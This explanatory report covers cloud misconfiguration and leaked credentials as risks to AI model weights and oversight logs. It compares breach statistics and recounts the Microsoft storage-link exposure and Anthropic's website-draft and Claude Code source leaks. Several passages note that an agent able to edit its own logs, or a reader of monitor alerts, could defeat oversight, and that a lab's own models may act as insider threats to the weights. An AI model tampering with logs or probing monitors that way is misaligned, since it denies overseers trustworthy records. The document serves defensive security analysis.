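# Cloud misconfiguration as a risk to AI model weights and oversight data

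## What are model weights and oversight data, and what counts as a misconfiguration?

A cloud misconfiguration is a wrong or missing setting in a working computer system that gives more access, or keeps fewer records, than the owner intended. In a typical case, someone at a company that rents storage from Amazon or Google makes a folder public to share one file and nobody changes it back, so anyone who finds the address can read the customer records in it. AI companies use the same kind of cloud services and can make the same mistakes, but they also store the weights of their models and the records they use to check what those models do, which most firms do not have.

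### Model weights

Today's AI models are networks of simple processing units, and a weight is the strength of the connection between two units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), when a model gets an example wrong during training, software adjusts the weights so that the model does better. The weights therefore store what the model has learned. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or at the end of training.

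A model's weights are stored as a large file, but one that fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described the weights of Anthropic's model Claude as one terabyte-sized file. The research organisation RAND (2024), whose study of weight security underlies much of the later debate, says the size helps defenders because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or stop. The help is modest, since two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second.

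RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that weights form a single digital artifact, whereas research know-how is spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are therefore easier to secure, but one wrong setting on one folder could expose the whole model.

Most people who use a closed model never have access to its weights. They send text to the company's servers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and get text back. The company can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers of closed models often combine safety training with classifiers that screen content and enforcement of usage rules. The classifiers and enforcement are separate from the weights, so a stolen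 copy of the weights comes without them. The copy keeps the effects of safety training, but Thiergart warned in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that whoever steals a model can remove the training.

Running a stolen model is also much cheaper than training one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone who already has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and an attacker might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The company cannot recall a stolen copy the way it can close a customer's account. These concerns don't apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights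 on purpose, so RAND leaves them out.

The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reports OpenAI's view that weights can't simply be kept offline, because models have to be online to be useful, for research as well as products. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists five settings in which RAND thinks weights need protection: training clusters, research, internal company use, the servers that answer the public, and installations on customers' premises. Thiergart adds researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice Thiergart expected labs to scale back. Extra copies matter because the weights are only as secure as their least protected copy, and RAND's list of routes to theft includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". Few of these uses require anyone to read the file itself. RAND prefers to let people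 and programs query the model through an interface that does not give access to the weights.

### Oversight data

Oversight data are the records a company uses to check what its AI systems do. They matter most for agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment to pursue a task over many steps. Transcripts record the model's inputs and outputs. Tool-call logs record its actions, such as changing files, sending messages and running programs. Reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, record the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. Oversight data also include alerts from monitoring software and the results of evaluations, which are tests that companies run on their models.

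These records can be very detailed. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents *TRACE*, a research tool that saves the complete text given to the model before each call, every tool call, and every change to the agent's stored memories and workspace files. It hides the logging software from the agent. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also lists messages between agents and the permissions attached to each action. It does not count prompts and answers alone as a record of reasoning, so by its definition a company may have years of transcripts but no reasoning traces.

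Oversight data has to stay secret. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can hold user content, private records and credentials, and can expose them to developers or auditors who don't need them. A log store can therefore leak passwords. Anyone who reads enough monitor alerts can also learn what the monitor catches and what it misses.

Logs also have to be accurate. If an intruder, an employee or the agent itself can edit the log, it is poor evidence of what any of them did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for companies that deploy agents to protect their logs and make them tamper-evident, so that it is possible to tell afterwards if someone has altered a record.

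A log's completeness is its hardest property to judge from outside, because a missing entry leaves no trace. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* cites earlier work in which complete logs revealed unexpected behaviour that average test scores had hidden. But a log that is complete enough for an engineer can still lack information an investigator needs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the example of a tool history that shows that an agent sent a message, but not which user request authorised the recipient or whether the message included private data. Keeping a good log also doesn't amount to supervision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act treats recording events and human oversight as separate duties.

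The main concern with weights is that someone will copy them, but a setting can undermine oversight data without leaking anything. For example, logging may never have been switched on, logs may be kept for a week when investigators need them for a year, or the monitored agent may be able to write to the log store. The definition of misconfiguration therefore has to cover missing records as well as excess access.

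### Buckets, databases and the keys to them

Much of this material sits in storage buckets, which are containers for files in a cloud service, each with its own access settings. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has gradually made it harder to make a bucket public by accident. According to AWS's *Heads-Up*, its buckets have always been private by default, a master switch to block public access was added in 2018, and the switch has been on for every new bucket since April 2023. That last change did not apply to existing buckets. Owners can still turn the switch off, so if an AWS bucket created after the change is public, someone lifted the block.

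Customers have more to configure with a database, a program that stores records and answers queries about them. A company that installs its own database on a rented machine also decides whether the database requires a password and which networks can reach it.

A credential is a password, key or token that a system uses to identify whoever is requesting access. The system checks only the credential, so a copied key works as well as the original. Many credentials belong to software. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes a service account as an account that an application, rather than a person, typically uses. Any program that logs in as the account can reach everything the account can reach. Some logins use short-lived credentials that expire automatically. Others use a key that works until someone cancels it, and Google advises customers to avoid such keys where they can. Google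 also tells customers to give each account only the permissions its task requires, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. This rule matters a great deal at an AI lab because a service account that can read checkpoints can expose the weights as readily as a senior researcher's login. OpenAI's 2024 description of its research systems, which Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* summarises, included narrow, time-limited access for researchers.

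Cloud providers share security work with their customers. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the provider handles security "of" the cloud (buildings, hardware and basic software) and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. The exact division depends on the service. A customer who rents bare machines must maintain the operating system, while one who rents a finished application mostly manages settings and accounts. But the US National Security Agency explains in *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) that in every arrangement, customers typically remain responsible for their data, accounts and access rules. The agency finds that customers often assume the provider protects more than it does. Providers' platforms carry out customers' instructions with no human check, and providers have no duty to notice when an outsider exploits a customer's mistake. An AI company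 that runs its own data centre must do both the provider's and the customer's share of the work.

### Four causes that reports often mix

News stories and even official statistics use words such as "hack" and "leak" for events with different causes. Four kinds of event need separate names because each needs a different fix.

| Cause | What is wrong | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | The software works, but a setting is wrong or missing | The owner corrects the setting |
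| Leaked credential | A valid password, key or token is in the wrong hands | The owner cancels the credential |
| Software flaw | The program's own code has an error that lets an outsider past correct settings | The maker writes a fix and the owner installs it; for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the maker at first use, no fix exists yet |
| Insider | A person with legitimate access abuses it | The employer limits what one person can do alone |

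Published sources classify misconfiguration differently. The *misconfiguration* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, says that NIST generally uses "vulnerability" for both software flaws and configuration problems, but that one of its testing programmes uses the word only for software flaws. Whether a statistic about "vulnerabilities" includes open storage buckets therefore depends on who compiled it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly analysis of incidents from almost a hundred contributors, sorts actions into seven categories, including Hacking, Misuse and Error. Error includes many kinds of staff mistakes besides misconfiguration. Verizon also counts an employee who leaves papers in a seat pocket as an actor behind the event, so its figure for "internal" actors includes careless employees as well as malicious ones. Its ranking of the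 ways attackers first get in excludes Error and Misuse breaches, so readers cannot use it to judge how common misconfiguration is.

RAND's list of 38 routes to weight theft comes closer to the fourfold division. It has separate headings for incorrect configuration, exposed credentials, unpatched or unknown software flaws, and human intelligence (such as bribery, extortion and planting job candidates). The insider heading may need to include labs' own AI models, which Thiergart argued labs should treat as a new type of insider threat.

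One incident can have several causes. Suppose a lab keeps its agents' transcripts in a storage bucket. An engineer makes the bucket public so that an outside evaluator can read a few of them that afternoon, then forgets to make it private again. One transcript contains a service-account key that an agent printed while fixing an error. The account exists to run evaluations, but nobody limited its permissions to that task, so it can also access the lab's checkpoints. When the lab discovers the open bucket months later, it finds that nobody had turned on the log of who reads what.

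A newspaper would call this an open bucket. An investigator who found that someone had used the key might classify it as stolen credentials, or as an insider incident if that person was one of the lab's own contractors. Each label would be partly right. The lab made three configuration errors (the public bucket, the wide permissions and the missing log) and leaked one credential. Avoiding any one of the public bucket, the printed key or the wide permissions would have kept the weights safe from the key. Choosing a single "root cause" for such a case is a judgment by whoever compiles the table, and totals by cause depend on thousands of these judgments.

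### Exposure, breach and prediction

The imaginary lab does not know whether it lost anything. Its transcripts were exposed, meaning that outsiders could reach them, whether or not anyone did. A breach is confirmed access by someone not entitled to the data. Verizon similarly defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure, "not just potential exposure". The distinction is sound, but confirmation usually depends on access logs, so a company that kept none may never be able to report a breach, however many people copied its files. Breach counts are therefore too low where record-keeping was worst, while exposure counts include many open buckets that no outsider ever accessed. The NSA thinks breaches probably happen more often than organisations report them.

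Can the long record of such events at ordinary companies predict what will happen to weights and oversight data? That depends on what the prediction is about. The expected number of losses from any one cause is roughly a product:

losses = opportunities for the fault × chance of the fault at each opportunity × chance that someone finds and uses it before the owner repairs it

Breach statistics reflect this product for the average victim. An AI lab may differ on every term, with more copies to guard, more skilled engineers and more determined enemies. The number of losses would apply to a lab only if these differences cancelled out. The shares, such as the proportion due to misconfiguration, would apply if the differences multiplied every cause by about the same factor. More determined enemies probably would not affect every cause equally, because even an amateur can read an open bucket, while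 few attackers can find a zero-day.

The public record also omits some kinds of loss more often than others. Suppose that misconfiguration and state espionage each cause 100 losses, and that half of the misconfiguration losses become public but only 5 percent of the espionage losses do. The public record would then show 50 misconfiguration losses and 5 espionage losses, so misconfiguration would seem to cause 91 percent of the losses when it actually causes half. These numbers are invented, but the real record is skewed in the same direction. RAND writes that most advanced, persistent intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Verizon gives a similar but milder warning about comparing industries, because reporting rules and sample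 sizes differ.

Few known incidents involving model weights are available to test predictions from the general record. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked, and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from a frontier lab's own systems. For now, a test has to use milder events, namely exposures and leaked credentials at AI companies. A match there would be good evidence that labs make the same mistakes as everyone else, but much weaker evidence of how a capable thief would choose to get in.

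## How often do open storage, unprotected databases and leaked credentials cause breaches?

In recent datasets, stolen, weak or missing credentials account for 9 to 47 percent of break-ins, and misconfiguration accounts for up to 29 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in how the compilers count. Their headline figures also combine open storage buckets with unprotected databases, so they don't show which of the two does more damage.

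Other researchers count exposures directly by checking large numbers of websites or code repositories and recording what an outsider could read. Their scans find far more cases than the breach datasets contain, but rarely show whether anyone took the data.

### How recorded break-ins began

Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR), which pools cases from many contributors, is the largest of the breach collections. The latest edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026) and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries (Security Point Break, 2026). Attackers first got in through a software flaw in 31 percent of cases, up from 20 percent a year earlier, and through credential abuse in 13 percent.

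Credentials used to rank much higher. Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024) put them at nearly 38 percent in the 2024 edition, and a forum post by NHI Mgmt Group quotes 22 percent from the 2025 edition. The latest drop, to 13 percent, is partly because Verizon began counting pretexting separately, which it said lowered the credential figure. In pretexting, an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust. Security experts quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) warned against treating credential abuse as a secondary concern.

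Verizon's ranking of how attackers first get in excludes staff mistakes, so the closest figure to a misconfiguration share comes from a chart of human involvement in breaches in the 2025 edition, which DomainTools reproduced. Of the 10,798 breaches it covers, 32 percent involved credential abuse, 23 percent involved social tricks such as phishing, and 14 percent involved errors. Accidental misconfiguration is only one kind of error, so its share must have been below 14 percent, perhaps well below.

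Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates intrusions for the victims, works from a narrower set of cases. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Software flaws were again the most common first way in, at 32 percent. SecurityWeek lists the next three as voice phishing (11 percent), prior compromise (10 percent) and stolen credentials (9 percent). Prior compromise means that someone else had already broken in and passed the access on. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that these percentages exclude cases in which Mandiant could not identify the first way in.

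Misconfiguration is not in Mandiant's top four, but Mandiant's way of collecting data would exclude most open buckets anyway. A company that finds and closes a public folder has no intruder to expel and little reason to hire a team that specialises in targeted attacks.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* is the most useful source for misconfiguration because it counts it separately. Several Google security teams, including Mandiant, compile the report twice a year, and it covers incidents in customers' cloud environments. For the first half of 2025, it put weak or absent credentials at 47.1 percent of incidents, misconfiguration at 29.4 percent and compromised interfaces at 11.8 percent. In the second half, software flaws ranked first at 44.5 percent, ahead of credentials at 27.2 percent, according to TechRadar's *The cloud threat landscape is rapidly shifting*. Misconfiguration fell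 to 21 percent, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*.

That fall may mean very little, because the samples may have been small. The first-half percentages match 16, 10 and 4 cases out of 34, and a smaller category in the same data, at 2.9 percent, matches one case out of 34. The second-half percentages fit a sample of 81 almost as well. If those were the sample sizes, misconfiguration incidents rose from 10 to 17 while their share fell, and chance could easily explain the fall.

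IBM studies a sample of breached organisations rather than a set of incidents. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the fieldwork, and IBM pays for it, analyses the results and publishes them. The latest edition covered 602 organisations, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Phishing was the most common way in, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* lists the abuse of valid accounts among the other leading ones. The previous edition sorted breaches by root cause, and AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity* gives the results as 51 percent malicious attacks, 26 percent human error and 23 percent IT failure. A storage bucket left open by accident would presumably count as human error, a category that also includes all other staff mistakes.

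IBM has also begun to ask about AI, and more than a fifth of organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications (IBM, 2026). Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, reports that about one in five of the companies with an AI-related incident were breached through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. Misconfiguration alone must therefore account for a smaller share. The 92 percent in the headline is the share of affected companies with inadequate access controls for AI. Without the same figure for companies that had no incident, it isn't evidence that poor controls caused the incidents. These are also ordinary businesses that use AI, and few of them would hold the weights of a leading model.

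| Dataset | What one case is | Misconfiguration | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2026 edition | A confirmed breach, by first way in | Not in the ranking | 13% |
| Verizon, 2025 edition | A confirmed breach, by people's part in it | Below 14% (all staff errors) | 32% |
| Mandiant, 2025 | An investigated attack with a known first way in | Not in the top four | 9% |
| Google Cloud, first half of 2025 | An incident in a customer's cloud environment | 29.4% | 47.1% (weak or absent) |
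| Google Cloud, second half of 2025 | An incident in a customer's cloud environment | 21% | 27.2% (weak or absent) |

### Why the shares disagree

Breach reports differ in what they count as a cause. Unit 42, the investigation team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90 percent of its cases. Mandiant, which does similar work, attributes 9 percent of its cases to stolen credentials. Both figures can be right because Mandiant assigns each case a single initial way in, while Unit 42 counts a case if poor control of accounts mattered at any stage, including after the intruder was inside.

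If a caller persuades a help-desk worker to reset an employee's password and then logs in as that employee, Mandiant would class the attack as voice phishing, Unit 42 would class it as an identity weakness, and a journalist might reasonably call it a stolen password. These categories probably overlap most in the cloud, where voice phishing was the most common category in Mandiant's cases, at 23 percent. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes intruders collecting long-lived login tokens as part of these attacks. Many cases outside the 9 percent therefore involve stolen credentials too.

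Google's "weak or absent credentials" category includes both guessable passwords and databases with no password at all. A missing password counts as misconfiguration under the definition used here, because it is a missing setting in a working system, but Google's headline figures don't separate the two. Misconfiguration therefore caused somewhere between 29.4 percent of incidents (if none of the category were missing passwords) and 76.5 percent (if all of it were) in the first half of 2025. For the second half, the range is 21 to 48.2 percent.

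A single report can give several figures for the same cause. In Verizon's 2025 report, credentials played a part in 22 percent of breaches by one count, in 32 percent of the breaches in its chart on human involvement, and in 88 percent of basic attacks on web applications. The 88 percent figure covers attacks on login pages and similar targets, where stolen passwords are the obvious tool, so quoting it without that qualification would make passwords look like the cause of nearly every breach.

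How cases enter a dataset matters at least as much. Every organisation in these samples has already had an incident, so the shares describe how breaches happen, not how likely a company is to have one. The samples are also skewed towards incidents that someone noticed. The typical intrusion in Mandiant's data lasted 14 days before discovery, but Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 122 days for espionage. An espionage intrusion that began late in the year may not appear in that year's figures. An open bucket can go unnoticed for even longer, because copying its contents doesn't disrupt anything.

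Commercial interest also has some influence, though probably more on the headlines than on the counts. Every organization that compiled these counts sells security products or services. IBM led its press release with the $6 million average cost of breaches in which attackers used AI, and gave the average for all breaches as $4.99 million. The headline of Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) then wrongly gave $6 million as the average for all breaches.

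### What scans of the internet find

In September 2026 the security company UpGuard reported 16,326 databases that anyone could read without logging in. All of them ran on Supabase, a service that stores data for websites and apps. UpGuard had started from about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase, so roughly 5 percent led to an open database. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, explains that UpGuard mostly looked at table layouts and column names and didn't download the contents. In more than half the databases, the layouts and names suggested personal information. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* gives the exact figure as 9,104.

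UpGuard opened a few of the databases to confirm the problem was real. One belonged to a service for makers of adult content and held more than 100,000 private messages and records on 65,467 users, including details from identity documents. Another, connected with the consular service of an African country, held the addresses of 25,000 people. A firm that helps people move to Canada had stored 884 passwords in readable form. UpGuard told the owners wherever it confirmed a serious exposure.

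Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that the researchers trace many of these cases to apps built by AI coding agents. An agent can create the tables and connect them to a working app without setting rules for who may read what. The app behaves normally for its users, so the missing rules are easy to overlook. Supabase has since changed its defaults so that new tables no longer open to outside queries automatically. Existing tables kept their old permissions, as existing storage buckets did after Amazon's change.

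These counts depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. Symbiotic Security's *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps* found some flaw in 98 percent of the apps and a critical one in 16 percent. But 1,039 of the 1,072 lacked an optional instruction that limits which code a browser will run, and its absence alone exposes no data. The firm also reported a high-severity flaw in 308 sites because one type of Supabase key was visible in their code. According to Antipov, Supabase designed these keys to be public and relies on the database's own access rules to protect data. Only 39 sites, or 3.6 percent, had tables that a stranger could read. An earlier scan, described in TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware ridden apps*, found critical flaws in 170 of 1,645 apps, about 10 percent.

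News reports can also change what a count means. The Israeli firm Red Access examined apps and sites made with four popular AI-assisted building tools. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported 380,000 publicly accessible items, about 5,000 of them with sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* described the 5,000 as apps with essentially no access control, of which close to 2,000 seemed to expose private data. The share with sensitive data is 1.3 percent of all public items in the Axios report, but about 40 percent of the unprotected apps in the PPC Land report. Many of the 380,000 were probably websites that their owners wanted to be public.

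The result also depends on what is counted. Intruder, a company that checks its customers' systems for weak points, found that 26 percent of more than 3,000 customers had at least one exposed database running MySQL, a widely used database program (Mitchell, 2026, *Intruder finds exposed MySQL databases in 26% of firms*). A firm with a thousand databases counts even if only one is exposed, so the share of databases exposed could be far lower. "Exposed" here means that the database can be reached from the internet, though it may still require a password.

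### Credentials in public code

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, publishes a yearly survey of those exposed in public code on GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share their work. Programmers sometimes write passwords or keys, which GitGuardian calls secrets, directly into a program and then publish the program. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets during 2025. The count has risen every year since 2021, when it was about 11 million.

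The latest increase was 34 percent, the largest in a single year that GitGuardian has recorded. But GitGuardian also reports scanning 43 percent more commits, which are saved changes to a program, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6 percent. It also found twice as many leaks in AI-assisted commits, so the average may combine careful programmers with careless use of AI tools.

The 28.65 million figure covers only secrets in public GitHub commits. It excludes keys in private repositories, chat messages and log files, and includes keys that their owners soon cancelled. It isn't a count of breaches, and GitGuardian doesn't present it as one.

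### A worked example: the Lovable scan

Lovable builds apps from written descriptions. In November 2026 the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper *Handelsblatt* published an analysis of apps made with it. Crissy Field found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that kept their data in Supabase. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 24,664 of these sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in, and that in 7,403 of those the records included e-mail addresses.

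Dobler (2026), in *Tausende Lovable-Apps legen Nutzerdaten ohne Login offen*, uses the 7,403 figure. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, reports about 4,000 leaking apps, which matches neither of the other counts and may come from a stricter test of which data are sensitive. With three counts and two possible denominators, the same scan gives six possible values for the share of Lovable apps that leak.

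| Apps counted as leaking | Share of the 34,545 examined | Share of the 159,041 found |
|---|---|---|
| 24,664 that sent any records | 71.4% | 15.5% |
| 7,403 that sent e-mail addresses | 21.4% | 4.7% |
| About 4,000, in Ganglani's version | 11.6% | 2.5% |

The highest figure is 28 times the lowest. The 71.4 percent figure overstates mistakes, because many apps use the same database for data that every visitor is meant to see, such as a shop's product list. The figures in the right-hand column are too low, because they count as safe the other 124,496 projects, which Crissy Field never examined. Of the six figures, 21.4 percent is the best estimate of how often a Lovable app with a Supabase database gives out personal details, although some of the e-mail addresses it includes may be contact details that people chose to publish.

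Crissy Field's result for Lovable apps is still hard to reconcile with UpGuard's. In the same year, UpGuard found signs of personal data in 9,104 Supabase databases from about 300,000 domains, or 3 percent. Lovable apps may well be less secure than the average Supabase site, since many of their makers have never had to set an access rule. The methods also differed. Crissy Field recorded what each page sent to a visitor, while UpGuard checked mainly for one common type of table and would have missed many databases with a different layout. UpGuard's figure is therefore probably too low, but nobody has published a comparison of the two methods on the same apps.

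### From exposure to breach

None of the percentages for Lovable is a share of breaches. Calculating one would require knowing which of the open databases an outsider had copied, and the scans don't establish that. The share therefore depends on how a compiler treats the unknown cases. Verizon's sample has about 22,000 confirmed breaches. If Verizon added UpGuard's 9,104 databases with personal data, that single scan would make up 29 percent of the enlarged total. But Verizon counts only confirmed disclosures, so it leaves out an open database until somebody shows that data got out.

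Very roughly, GitGuardian found 10,000 leaked secrets for every breach that Verizon attributes to credentials. Thirteen percent of Verizon's 22,000 breaches is about 2,900, and GitGuardian found 28.65 million leaked secrets over nearly the same twelve months. Many of those 2,900 breaches will have started with a phished or guessed password rather than a secret in public code, so the number of leaks per resulting breach is higher still. But Verizon's data covers only some of the world's breaches, and some thefts go unrecorded because a thief who logs in with a valid key looks much like the key's owner. Counting those missing breaches would lower the ratio.

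The ratio also averages over keys that differ greatly in importance. Many of the 28.65 million probably open a test account or hobby project that a thief would ignore, while a few open systems a company depends on.

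## What have AI companies left open by mistake?

Microsoft left open backups of employees' computers, and Anthropic left open thousands of unpublished website files and the source code of a leading product. No one reported that an outsider had reached a secret model's weights in any of these three cases. The two Anthropic cases happened within a week of each other in March 2026. The Microsoft case is older, but it is the closest of the three to how a company might lose a checkpoint, because it began with researchers sharing model files through cloud storage.

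### Microsoft's sharing link

In July 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers added a download link to a public GitHub page that offered code and models for image recognition. The link led to a storage account in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The researchers meant to share the models, but the link also opened everything else in the account. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. It reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the account held 38 terabytes of private data.

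The private files included backups of two employees' workstations, in which Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) said that the backups belonged to two former employees, that the messages were between them and their colleagues, and that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It did not explain how other services could be safe when passwords had been exposed, though the passwords may have stopped working when the two employees left.

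An Azure storage account can hold many containers of files. A user can share them through a link with a shared access signature (SAS) token, which puts the permission in the web address, so anyone with the address can use it without logging in. The user chooses whether the link covers one file, one container or the whole account, whether it lets people change files or only read them, and when it expires. Microsoft's link covered the whole account, allowed full control and was valid until October 2051. Wiz says a link with these settings gives essentially the same access as the account's own key.

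The two companies' accounts suggest different causes. Microsoft says a researcher inadvertently included the token in the address, which would make this a leaked credential. Wiz says the page told readers to download the models from that address. In that case, the researchers published the link on purpose but mistakenly made its access too broad, which is a misconfiguration.

Full control meant that a stranger could have deleted or overwritten the files, including the published models. According to Wiz, the models were in a file format that can carry runnable code along with the weights. An attacker could have hidden malicious code in a model, and it would have run on the computers of researchers who downloaded and opened the model. They would have had little reason for suspicion, since the link came from Microsoft's own page. Neither company reported tampering, but a company has to protect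 even the weights it gives away, because users need to know that nobody has altered them.

Microsoft would have struggled to notice the link by looking at the storage account, which still appeared private. With this type of token, the user's browser creates the link and signs it with the account's key. Azure doesn't record this, so administrators have no list of links to check. They can log the use of such links, but they have to turn on logging for each account and pay extra for it, and the logs include only links that someone has used. To cancel a link, an administrator has to replace the account's key, which also disables every other link signed with it.

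Microsoft said that neither Azure's storage nor the token feature had a vulnerability, and that users should create and handle tokens properly. Wiz blamed the practice of sharing data through this type of token and recommended that companies avoid it for external sharing. Microsoft is right that the software worked as designed, but Wiz's explanation accounts better for how long the mistake lasted, since a company can't easily correct a setting it has no way to list.

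The first version of the link would have stopped working on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October someone extended it by thirty years. Microsoft recommends that such links last an hour or less. It cancelled the link's token on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. The account was open for more than 20 months after the extension, or for two years and eleven months in total if the first version gave equally broad access, which Wiz's timeline does not specify.

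Microsoft rescans its own public code for leaked secrets, and the scan detected this link, but the finding was marked as a false positive. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause. It has also extended a check that runs on all public code on GitHub. The check used to flag links to especially sensitive content, such as private keys, and now covers any link with excessive permissions or an expiry date too far in the future.

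Neither company has said whether anyone besides Wiz used the link to read the private files. Microsoft also hasn't said whether logging was on for the account. If it was off, Microsoft may have no way to find out whether anyone else read them.

### Anthropic's unpublished website files

Anthropic exposed files by mistake through a default setting in its content management system, an off-the-shelf program for publishing web pages. The company stored its website's text, images and documents in the program, which made every uploaded file public unless the user marked it as private. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that close to 3,000 files were open to the public although Anthropic had never published them on its news or research pages.

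Amazon's storage buckets are private by default. A public default is more reasonable in a program for running a website, because a company usually uploads logos and photographs to publish them. But Anthropic's staff put drafts in the same system, and a draft stayed private only if someone remembered to change the setting.

Most of the files were unused assets such as banners and logos. One was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had finished training but not released. Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026) quotes the draft's claim that Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also set out a plan to give cyber defenders early access. Other files included a PDF about a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's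 parental leave.

Security researchers Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge found the documents separately. Fortune asked Pauwels to review the material and told Anthropic about it on 26 March, and Anthropic closed public access the same day. Nobody has published the date the files first became public. Since many were left over from earlier blog posts, some could have been open for a long time.

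Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its own AI tools had nothing to do with it. According to the company, the files were early drafts and did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Nothing Nolan or the two researchers described contradicts this.

Outsiders learned from the draft that a very capable model existed. When Fortune asked about it, Anthropic confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing the model. A letter on the website of Rep. Latta, a member of the US Congress, argues that restricted systems become targets soon after people learn what they can do. It mentions that unauthorised users reportedly got access to Mythos through a vendor's environment. That incident was not a theft of weights, and nothing public connects it to the draft. Anthropic was preparing to announce the model anyway.

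### The source code of Claude Code

Five days after Anthropic closed public access to the website files, it accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, a program that developers install on their own computers to have Claude write and run software. The program gives the model instructions for using tools and limits what the model may do with them. The model itself runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic distributes the program through npm, a public registry of software packages.

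Anthropic accidentally exposed the full source code of Claude Code when it released version 2.1.88. Companies that keep their source code secret usually publish a compressed version that people find hard to read, but this release also included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compressed version to the original code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the source map pointed to an archive of the source code in Anthropic's own cloud storage, and that anyone could download the archive. It held about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of code.

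If so, Anthropic made two mistakes by shipping the debugging file and leaving the archive open. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) also describes the archive. But *Inside Claude Code* describes the source map as a key that the finder used to decode the files, and does not mention an archive, so it is unclear whether requiring a login for the archive would have prevented the leak.

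A default setting may have contributed here too. According to InfoQ, the software that Anthropic used to build Claude Code creates source maps unless a developer turns them off. Someone then had to keep the file out of the package. Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said releasing a new version involved a few manual steps and "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". Cherny blamed the process instead of a colleague, and he says in ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* that the team has already automated more of the work.

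In *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), Paz offered a harsher explanation, that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. If Anthropic is right, the file got through with the normal safeguards in place, which is not much more reassuring.

Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, announced the discovery on X at 4:23 a.m. New York time on 31 March. VentureBeat says that Anthropic had released the version earlier that morning, while *Inside Claude Code* gives the date as 30 March. Both may be right, since the first three hours of 31 March in New York are still 30 March in California. Either way, an outsider probably needed only a few hours to find the mistake.

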